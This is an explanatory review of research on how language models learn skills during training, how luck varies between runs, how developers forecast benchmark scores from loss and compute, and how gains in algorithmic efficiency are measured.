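
Demand is the share of training examples that need the skill, and difficulty depends on what the network can already do. By this rule, if one skill is three times as hard as another but ten times as common, the network learns it first. In the 64-task experiment, where all the tasks were equally complex, the rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80.

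The training data can also change whether a network builds on its earlier skills. When a composite task was only 1.1 times as common as the simpler task it was built from, the network learned the simpler task first, but when the composite task was five times as common, the network usually learned it directly.

Minniti and colleagues then trained a small transformer to turn numerals into English number names, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six", and extracted 13 candidate skills from its checkpoints. A simplified model built from these skills matched the original's predictions 84.7% of the time. Later skills tended to be needed less often. They have not yet tested the method on ordinary text, where nobody knows the correct list of skills in advance.

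The shared learning order that Liu and colleagues found in real language models covered 91 tasks, 53 of them simple and 38 composite tasks made by chaining simple ones. The models learned copying first, then simple changes to words and finding facts in a passage, then logic and general knowledge, and finally multi-step arithmetic. In 54 of 76 cases, they learned a composite task no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases they learned it before one of its parts, and in three cases, all involving finding the first letter of a word, they learned it before both. Two models with 7 billion parameters, Amber and Crystal, had learning orders with a rank correlation of 0.87, even though one had trained mostly on ordinary prose and the other on data with a focus on code.

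Liu and colleagues could also predict when a model would learn a composite task, using the learning curves of other tasks that produced similar activity inside it. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. But the researchers measured that activity only on prompts the model had answered correctly, so the method can't forecast an ability the model doesn't yet have. They used only about 20 checkpoints per model, which is enough to establish the order in which a model learns tasks but not to tell a sudden gain from a gradual one.

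### Why small models miss rare tasks

Rare skills take longer to learn, but this alone doesn't explain why a small model can't catch up with a large one by training for longer. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue that a small model can't learn some parts of the data, even with unlimited text.

The Chinchilla formula can illustrate their argument. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, a model with 70 billion parameters and unlimited text would level off at a loss of 1.90. A model with 700 billion parameters would reach a slightly lower loss, 1.89, after only 14 trillion tokens. But with the original 2022 constants, the smaller model would have the lower loss, 1.77 compared with 1.81. The general argument therefore depends on uncertain constants, and experiments test it better.

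Huang and colleagues trained models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens, and inserted invented tasks into the text at controlled frequencies. One task was to compare two symbols according to a hidden ranking, and the other was to add them as on a clock face, starting again after the highest number. The symbols were 100 tokens chosen at random, so the models could not learn the tasks from ordinary text. The team kept half of the 10,000 possible examples of each task for testing. Only the larger models learned the tasks when they appeared least often, and these models also did well on the test examples, so they had not simply memorised answers.

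Huang and colleagues then kept the total number of examples the same but changed their spacing, from one in every batch of text to 100 together in every hundredth batch. Longer gaps led to a higher loss on the task. They attribute this to interference. A small network uses the same weights for the rare task and for common text, so the next few batches of ordinary text undo what it has just learned. A larger network keeps part of each improvement until the next examples arrive.

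Measurements of the weight updates support this explanation. In the billion-parameter model, updates from ordinary text were almost unrelated to the direction that would improve the comparison task. In a model with 20 million parameters, such updates often pushed the weights strongly along that direction by accident. The evidence comes from two very simple tasks. The researchers also did not train small language models for unusually long periods, so they have not shown that such models could never learn the tasks. The researchers suggest that developers who want a particular ability may do better by adding more examples of it than by building a larger model.

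### Luck between training runs

Researchers who study scaling usually train one network of each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from luck. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training data. In one experiment, 200 networks of each size learned to add numbers with up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. The share in the high-scoring group rose mostly gradually with size.

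To see how this can look like a sudden jump, suppose that successful networks score 90% on a test and unsuccessful ones score 5%.

| Share of runs that succeed | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 22% |
| 40% | 5% | 39% |
| 60% | 90% | 56% |
| 80% | 90% | 73% |

When the share of successful runs rises from 40% to 60%, the median jumps by 85 points, while the mean rises by 17, as it does at every other step. A researcher who trained only one network at each of those two sizes would have a 36% chance of seeing the ability appear, a 48% chance of seeing no change, and a 16% chance of seeing the ability disappear in the larger network.

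The two groups did not result from all-or-nothing scoring, since the networks still split when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst-predicted token, a continuous measure. But successful networks did appear suddenly at three layers, and no network with one or two layers did well. The skill therefore seems to require a minimum network size, which is smaller than the size at which a typical run succeeds.

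Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated this with the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They randomised its last layers in 80 different ways and trained each copy further on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When MMLU made up 5% of the mix, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher. A score near zero means that a copy failed to give valid answers, so the split mostly reflects whether copies had learned the answer format and is weaker evidence of differences in knowledge.

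In a third experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both a rule based on grammar and a rule based on word order. For "The dog that has barked is asleep", the grammatical rule moves "is" to the front, while the word-order rule moves "has" because it comes first. Most of the six-layer networks learned the grammatical rule and scored 100% on sentences that distinguish the two rules, but some learned the word-order rule and scored 0%.

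### Why token timings repeat while some abilities vary

These results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who found that a token's loss dropped at about the same point in three runs with different seeds. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) measured this more fully in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*. They trained five models with 124 million parameters, each with its own seed and data order, and followed a million tokens. Tokens' learning times, defined slightly differently, correlated at 0.84 between runs. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were.

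A token's learning time doesn't show when a model acquired the ability behind it, which could explain the conflict. A token is one word or part of a word at one place in a text, and a model may be able to predict it from common phrases that every network learns, but an ability has to work across many inputs, including unfamiliar ones. For example, code tokens are among the last that models learn, but predicting the next token of an existing program is still much easier than writing a working program.

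But this can't be the whole explanation, because some abilities vary between seeds even when researchers test them with a single token. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* describes such a test on Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. In one task, a model saw a sequence that began with "1" and ended with "9", then a repeat that stopped at "8", and had to predict the final "9". The probability of the right answer jumped at different times for different seeds. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did.

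The jump came from changes in which earlier tokens the model's attention layers used. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* copied the attention patterns of 16 units from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it, which gave the earlier model most of the improvement.

A more likely explanation is that luck matters most for tasks at the limit of what a network of a given size can learn, and for tasks where the training data leaves more than one solution open. Predicting most tokens in ordinary text fits neither description. Chang and colleagues found that rarer tokens, which are harder to predict, varied more between runs. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their arithmetic task when they changed the training mix. The orders in which the network learned examples under the two mixes had a correlation of 0.87, but they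 agreed less for examples learned late.

A correlation of 0.84 also allows for some chance variation between runs. If tokens' learning times typically differed from the average by a factor of about three, the same token's learning time would still typically differ between two runs by a factor of almost two.

Averages hide much of this variation. If a network had a 50% chance of learning each of 1,000 equally important abilities, two networks would differ on about 500 of them, but their totals would typically differ by only about two percentage points. Real abilities are much less random than this, since different models learn them in similar orders. Even so, the example shows why training runs with similar loss curves can produce models with different abilities.

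Studies of larger models are consistent with this. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that, across eight seeds, 1.3-billion-parameter models varied widely on many benchmarks, while their perplexity on Wikipedia was relatively stable. Fixing the order of the data did not remove the variation. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three 3-billion-parameter models had average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, but their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers 50 training runs of the same five sizes of Pythia, describes training as highly consistent across seeds, apart from a few outliers.

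It is unclear how much luck affects the largest models. Larger networks succeeded more reliably on any given task, but as models grow, they also become able to learn harder tasks, where success may depend on luck in the same way. Developers can't afford to repeat their largest training runs to find out.

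## Tests of forecasting abilities from loss

Before an expensive training run, developers want to know what the new model will be able to do. Researchers usually forecast this in two steps. They fit a scaling law to small models and use it to forecast the larger model's loss. They then fit a second curve that converts loss into a score on a particular test, and read off the score at the forecast loss.

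### From compute to loss to score

The first curve is the usual power law with a floor, which *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) fits to training compute. For the score, most researchers use a sigmoid, which Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, write in a form equivalent to this:

score = d + a/(1 + exp(b(L − L₀)))

Here d is the score a model gets by guessing, a is the most it can gain above that, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the rise, and b is the steepness. The loss can be the average over ordinary held-out text or the loss on the test's correct answers. Hu and colleagues point out that, with ordinary text, the method assumes that the average loss contains everything needed to predict every test and that the sigmoid is the right shape.

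Small errors in loss can become large errors in score. Suppose a test has four options per question, and the fitted curve is

score = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + exp(40(L − 0.80)))

If researchers forecast a loss of 0.80, they will predict a score of 62.5%. If the model's loss turns out to be 0.82, it will score 48%. A 2.5% error in the loss therefore causes an error of about 14 points in the score. The same difference in loss between 0.90 and 0.92 would change the score by less than one point. The method is least reliable where an ability is growing fastest.

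The curve itself may also be wrong. The table compares the curve above with one that has a midpoint of 0.75 and a steepness of 26.7.

| Loss | Score, midpoint 0.80 | Score, midpoint 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| 0.90 | 26.3% | 26.3% |
| 0.85 | 33.9% | 29.9% |
| 0.80 | 62.5% | 40.6% |
| 0.75 | 91.1% | 62.5% |

Someone who had tested only models with losses of 0.90 or more could not tell these curves apart. The curves' predicted scores differ by at most 0.2 points in that range, while the random error on a test of 1,000 questions is about 1.4 points. At a loss of 0.80, the predictions differ by 22 points.

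### Forecasts that came close

The best-known forecast dates from 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on its own code from models with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from HumanEval, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. That forecast did not go through loss. OpenAI fitted a power law directly to training compute, C:

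−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α·C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem. For a single problem, the formula is the same as the one used with PassUntil, with compute in place of model size. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate, and reported that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

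OpenAI recorded these forecasts before training finished, which makes them a real test. However, the average logarithm of the pass rate does not determine the overall pass rate. Two problems with pass rates of 1% and 100% have the same average logarithm as two problems with pass rates of 10%, but the overall pass rates are 50.5% and 10%. The law also covered only problems that every small model used to fit it had solved at least once. On another test, Hindsight Neglect, performance had declined with scale among smaller models, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI conceded that some capabilities remained hard to predict.

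Meta used the two-step method to forecast how its largest Llama 3 model would do on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) uses the log-probability of the right answers as the intermediate quantity, rather than the loss on general text. The largest training run used several thousand times the compute of the models used to fit the first curve, and the forecast was only slightly too low. For the second curve, Meta added its older Llama 2 models. Some of these already did well on the test, so this curve did not have to extend as far beyond the data.

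Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, used ordinary loss and forecast an average over many tasks. They trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text. The average share of wrong answers followed the curve

average error = ε − k·e^(−γL)

where ε, k and γ are fitted constants. They used this curve to forecast the results of models with 6.9 billion parameters, from experiments that took a twentieth of the compute. The table gives the gap between the forecast and actual error rates, as a percentage of the actual rate.

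| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy (science) | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | OpenBookQA (science) | HellaSwag (likely next event) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

The median miss on a single task was about 17%. If 17 tasks had independent errors of that size, their average would typically be off by about 4%. Averaging could therefore account for most of the improvement, and the 0.05% figure probably involves some luck. The researchers also chose the 17 tasks from a set of 46 because at least one model with 154 million parameters had beaten chance on them by ten points or more.

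The forecast depended heavily on one training run. When Gadre and colleagues removed a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the second fit, the error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. That model accounted for nearly 90% of the compute in the fit. Without it, the largest remaining run used less than 1/250 as much compute as the run they were forecasting.

### Equal loss and equal scores

Converting loss into a score works only if models with the same loss do equally well on the test. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) checked this with models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, all trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested throughout training on 12 tasks. On each task, the scores of all three models fell on one curve when plotted against loss. So did most scores from 28 smaller models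 trained separately on different amounts of text.

On eight of the tasks, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, they stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, the school mathematics problem set GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Du and colleagues still found the turning point on MMLU and C-Eval when they switched to continuous scores, so the scoring rule had not created it.

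This supports the idea that an ability can appear abruptly at a particular loss. But Du and colleagues found the threshold by training models past it, and they stress that nobody could have extrapolated to it from models with higher losses. A loss of 2.2 also isn't meaningful for another company's models, because the value depends on the training text and the tokenizer.

Later work has extended the result within limits. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which the relation between loss and capability held despite changes in network design, training settings and even the tokenizer, as long as the training data stayed the same. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that models with 14 million to 600 million parameters followed a single curve for each task, whether they trained on repeated or paraphrased text. Olmo Hybrid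 fits this pattern less well, since its saving in training text was larger when measured by MMLU than by loss.

A change of training data can break the relation between loss and ability. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, that differed only in their training text. Both versions' loss was measured on the same dataset, C4, so that the values could be compared. The newer version began to beat guessing at a higher loss than the older one did, both on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. At some values of the loss, therefore, only the newer version could do better than guessing.

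### Why forecasts of single tasks fail

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast partly because they depend on the wrong answers as well as the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how these scores are calculated. A model first gives the right option a probability among all possible continuations. The testing software then keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. It gives a point if the right option has the highest probability.

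Even a perfect forecast of the probability a model gives the right option can lead to a wrong forecast of its score, because the score also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the wrong options. Suppose the right option has a probability of 0.4. If each of three wrong options has 0.2, the model's top choice is right. If one wrong option has 0.5 and the other two share the remaining 0.1, its top choice is wrong.

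Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely results on individual questions correlated with training compute in five model families. On ARC Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the researchers used the right option's original probability, but for only 40% after they rescaled the probabilities among the listed options. This share fell further for the final score. The Brier score, which had smoothed some of the jumps in their 2023 paper, did not restore the lost correlation because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

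Some of the last fall is unavoidable, because even a perfectly regular pattern can have a rank correlation below 0.75. This happens if every model gets a question wrong up to a certain amount of compute and right beyond it, and the switch comes in the first or last quarter of the models. This effect can't explain the fall from 90% to 40%, which happens before the software awards any points. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question. They have not shown that this works, and for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

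Many tasks do not follow a simple curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tasks from the work of Gadre and colleagues. Only 18 (39%) improved in the smooth way the method requires. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, was too noisy, showed no trend, or jumped. The 39% shouldn't be read as a general success rate, because most of the models were small and some of the tasks were too hard for them. However, developers who forecast from small-scale experiments also rely on small models.

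The text used to measure loss also changed the results. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models seemed much better on HellaSwag at the same loss. This is probably because RedPajama contains code, which lowers a model's loss on code without helping it much with the everyday events that HellaSwag tests. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, changing the text reversed which group looked better.

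The same test can also show different trends in different studies. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell with scale in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used more answer options and different prompts. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues excluded one test because a version of the testing software listed wrong answers as correct. They accept that better methods may overcome these difficulties, much as researchers learned to train neural networks reliably.

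### Abilities that small models do not yet show

Forecasting is hardest when every available model is still guessing. Snell and colleagues looked for earlier signs of an ability by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models rose above guessing at a higher loss than models that only saw a few examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning data moved the turning point further. The researchers described the score with a flat line that bends upward at a loss of E:

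score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here B is the score from guessing and A is the slope after the bend. They then fitted a formula for how E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (ln D)^α + c

To predict when an ordinary model would acquire the ability, they set D to the handful of examples in a normal prompt.

They fitted the formulas to OpenLLaMA models with 3 billion parameters and checked the forecasts on models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the predicted loss at the turning point was within 0.1 of the actual loss. Using earlier checkpoints, they could predict the turning point from models trained with 4.3 times less compute on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA (a test of grammar), and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA.

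A tolerance of 0.1 is generous. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the Chinchilla formula gives a difference in loss of 0.1 between models with 3 billion and 13 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. An error that large would amount to about a fourfold error in compute, which is as far ahead as the method forecast. Many of the errors were much smaller, though. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which Llama 2 models scored at most 0.16%. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but no Llama 2 model is large enough to test this.

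van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the test easier instead of changing the model. They give it part of a worked solution, either the opening or the whole text with some words hidden. In another version, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences the choice of each token. Even weak models then solve some problems, and their scores rise smoothly with the amount of help, H. In its simplest form, the law is

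score = σ(β₁ × log₁₀ C + β₂ × H + β₃)

where σ is the standard S-shaped curve and the β's are fitted constants. Help and compute can substitute for each other at a fixed rate. If half a solution is worth a hundredfold increase in compute, for example, a model trained with 10^20 FLOP that sees half of each solution will do as well as a model trained with 10^22 FLOP that sees none. Researchers fit the law to small models with various amounts of help, then set H to zero to forecast a large one. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling.

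They tested this on Delphi, a series of open models trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP. Without help, models below 10^22 FLOP solved 0.5% to 2% of GSM8K problems, while the largest solved 25.9%. A hinted law fitted to models with at most 10^20 FLOP predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points, extrapolating over a thousandfold increase in compute. An ordinary sigmoid's prediction was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models up to 10^22 FLOP.

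Hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3 across several model families and three tests, including AIME (a school mathematics competition) and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard expert questions). In one case, an ordinary curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models forecast a score of nearly 100% on AIME for a model that scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

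Forecasts using hints were more accurate than an ordinary sigmoid fitted to scores near zero, which is easy to beat, and than a method based on giving models repeated attempts. A more serious weakness is that the researchers chose the form of their law after seeing results from whole model families, including the largest models. Unlike OpenAI in 2023, they did not record a forecast for a model still in training. Random variation between training runs also affected the forecast error. With the stronger model's help, the average error on Delphi was 3.3 points when they averaged several runs at most compute levels, but 10.2 points when they used only the original run at each level.

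### Reach and accuracy

The forecasts differ greatly in how far they extend and how much they miss by.

| Forecast | Quantity | Increase in compute | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4's pass rates on groups of coding problems | At least 1,000 times | Small, but too high for the easiest group |
| Gadre and colleagues | Average over 17 tasks | 20 times | 0.05% to 2.9% of the error rate |
| Gadre and colleagues | Single tasks | 20 times | 2% to 82% of the error rate |
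| Snell and colleagues | Loss at which an ability appears | 1.9 to 4.3 times | Less than 0.1 in loss |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | Delphi's score on GSM8K | 1,000 times | Less than 3 points |

Whether the small models already solve some of the problems explains the differences better than the increase in compute does. OpenAI could extrapolate over a thousandfold increase because its small models already solved some problems, so the forecast continued a visible trend. Snell and colleagues started from models that were still guessing and extrapolated over about a fourfold increase. Hints make this harder case like OpenAI's by producing scores above zero.

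When a forecast first predicts loss and then converts loss to a score, it also helps if the curve for the second step already covers scores close to the one being forecast. Meta used its Llama 2 models for this, and Gadre and colleagues used their model with 1.4 billion parameters. Van Adrichem and colleagues describe how Held, who led the work on Delphi, fitted the curve to other developers' models because his own smaller models all scored at chance.

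The accurate long-range forecasts of particular abilities used measures other than average loss. OpenAI used pass rates, Meta used the probability of the right answers, and van Adrichem and colleagues used scores with hints. These forecasts show that some abilities are predictable, but give little evidence that loss alone is enough to predict them. Someone who knew only a future model's loss could estimate its average score on familiar tests if the training data stayed much the same, but could easily be wrong about any one ability.

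Other researchers forecast from quantities other than average loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits a power law directly from compute to the logarithm of accuracy, for models with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses task-specific measures to forecast across an 18-fold increase in compute. Hu and colleagues train a small neural network to predict a model's next test scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens.

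Nearly all of these tests use short questions with known answers. Safety teams are more concerned about long tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, where a single attempt by a leading model can cost $3,000 to $5,000. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest giving a model the first part of a successful attempt and letting it finish the task, but they have not yet tried this.

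## Measuring the many improvements developers make

Most of the forecasts above assume that developers will train the next model in much the same way as the last one, but developers usually change the data, network design or training settings. These changes, the second kind of small optimisation, have greatly reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance. However, estimates of the reduction vary enormously, and most of the changes are too small to measure well one at a time.

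### Estimating the total

Researchers measure an improvement by the compute it saves. If an old method takes 300 units of compute to reach a certain loss and a new one takes 100, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. Researchers call the overall trend in these savings algorithmic efficiency, although most estimates also include the effect of better data.

To estimate the trend, researchers collect the compute, performance and release date of many models and calculate how fast the compute needed for a given performance has fallen. Anson Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 with 231 language models. They found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The usual figure for the whole period is a 22,000-fold gain. But over eleven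 years, a halving time of 14.3 months would give a gain of about 600-fold, and one of 4.5 months would give a gain of nearly 700 million-fold.

Other methods give different rates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the gain at two to six times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) draws a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. It gets 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025, including post-training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reviews such estimates and finds error bars from 1.1 to 300 times a year.

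The line-drawing method can be very inaccurate when there are few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 244 million-fold (5^12) in a year. Statistical models avoid such results but need stronger assumptions. Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI notes that correcting for this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower.

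All these methods measure progress as a remainder. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the part of economic growth that labour and capital don't explain. The remainder also includes anything the researchers measured badly or left out.

### Removing one change at a time

A more direct approach, called ablation, is to take a modern model, undo one improvement, retrain it and see how much more compute it needs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used ablations in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to look for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. Their baseline was a transformer with 3.6 million parameters.

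| Newer method | What it changes | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer instead of after | How the network keeps its signals in a stable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | How training adjusts the weights | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | How the network represents word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | The function that transforms signals within a layer | 1.17 |
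| Newer learning-rate schedules | How the size of the adjustments changes during training | Under 1.05 |

They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that most language models used before transformers. All the changes they tested, including the switch to transformers, gave a combined gain of only 7.9 times. Adding other researchers' estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenizers raised this to about 76 times, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

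These tests used a target loss of 5.3 because it was the lowest that every altered model could reach. That loss corresponds to a perplexity of 200, which means the models predicted text very poorly. A gain measured at that level may not apply to a useful model.

The tests also showed that the gains don't always multiply. Multiplying the separate effects of four changes gives a combined gain of 3.55, but reversing all four together showed a gain of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would probably run worse than the original Model T, which would make the modern engine look more important than it is. Part of the shortfall comes from the method, because the 1.33 is based on curves fitted to models of many sizes, while the separate gains are based on individual training runs. When also measured from individual runs, the combined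 gain was 2.7.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested data and model design together. They took one publicly known training recipe and one collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models using combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. Because the training text varied, they compared the models by scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss. Better data gave a gain of 12, and better recipes gave a gain of 3.7.

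Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because a model that adds a data effect to a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. But independent savings in compute should multiply, to about 44 times over six years, and their joint estimate of 1.57 times a year compounds to only about 15 times. The effects on scores can therefore be additive even when the savings in compute overlap a great deal.

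### Gains that grow with compute

In Davidson's hypothetical example, mixture of experts has a compute-efficiency gain of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25, so it would save a team 9% of its compute at the smaller scale and 75% at the larger one. If the gain rose steadily between these points, it would increase by about 13% with each tripling of compute, without any new invention. An outsider who looked only at published models would count this increase as algorithmic progress.

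Gundlach and colleagues looked for this effect by training transformers and LSTMs of many sizes. After subtracting an assumed irreducible loss of 1.9, they fitted these power laws, where C is compute:

transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The transformer's curve is steeper than the LSTM's, so its advantage grows with compute. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs more compute by a factor proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. An older transformer without the later refinements had nearly the same slope as the modern one.

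Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, gave a total gain of 3,360 times. This is the product of three factors: 352 from the switch from LSTMs to early transformers, 3.7 from replacing Kaplan's advice on model size with Chinchilla's, and 2.6 from everything else. The first two, which both depend on scale, account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, where factors add up. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000.

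This explains much of the gap, but it relies on a very long extrapolation. The experiments stopped at around 10^17 FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 budget. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two slopes 25% smaller or larger, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also tuned transformers far more than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper curve. The factor of 3.7 uses the original Chinchilla constants, and it falls to 2.4 with Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected ones.

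It is also unclear which improvements depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture of experts as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, but the estimate is sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP in one and twentyfold at only 10^20 FLOP in the other. Some improvements may shrink as compute grows. Filtering out poor text helps small models, but according to another study that Forethought cites, it helps less with more compute, and with enough compute it may be best not to filter at all.

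### Whether small trials predict large runs

Developers can try most ideas only on small models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes innovations that help mainly at high compute from those that help at any scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an article on that work, argued that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A critic on the forum LessWrong replied that the three largest advances the article named had all begun at tiny scale. Both could be right, since someone can invent a method on a small model without being able to tell how valuable it will become.

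In *Small-Scale Experiments*, published in October 2026, researchers at Meta and New York University argue that small trials often mislead because the models haven't been tuned enough. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models with up to 268 million. With 4 combinations of training settings per model size, they saw no scaling law. With 64, they saw a rough one, and with 256, its predictions for the larger models were accurate.

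Small models need more tuning because a smaller share of settings works well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries on the larger model therefore have about a 73% chance of finding a setting that good, while the smaller model needs sixteen tries for the same chance. If a developer compares two methods on small models after a few tries each, one may do better only because its tries happened to include better settings.

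As a case study, the team tested whether to normalise signals before or after each part of a transformer layer, a question that researchers had worked on for nearly three years. Normalising before gave lower loss at the sizes they tested, which agrees with current practice. When they let each method have its own irreducible loss, the fitted curves crossed, so normalising after would give lower loss at some larger size. The curves did not cross when they assumed the same irreducible loss for both. Separate sets of 128 runs gave widely different values for the irreducible loss, so small trials can't settle what happens far beyond the tested range.

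The approach also applies only to changes in the model, because changing the training data can break the link between loss and capability. If Patel and Han are right that most of the gain came from data, small trials of this kind miss most of it.

### Gains too small to see

Suppose two models each answer about half of a 2,000-question test correctly. The standard error of each score, meaning its typical random error, is √(0.5 × 0.5/2,000), or 1.1 percentage points. For the difference between two independent scores it is √2 times as large, about 1.6 points. If each improvement adds half a point, the developer sees this:

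| Improvements | Total gain (points) | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 10 | 6.3 |

The developer can't reliably detect the first improvement alone but can easily detect the combined effect of all twenty. A single improvement of this size would look like a loss about 38% of the time, and an equally harmful change would look like a gain just as often. To reduce the standard error to a quarter of a point, the developer would need 80,000 questions.

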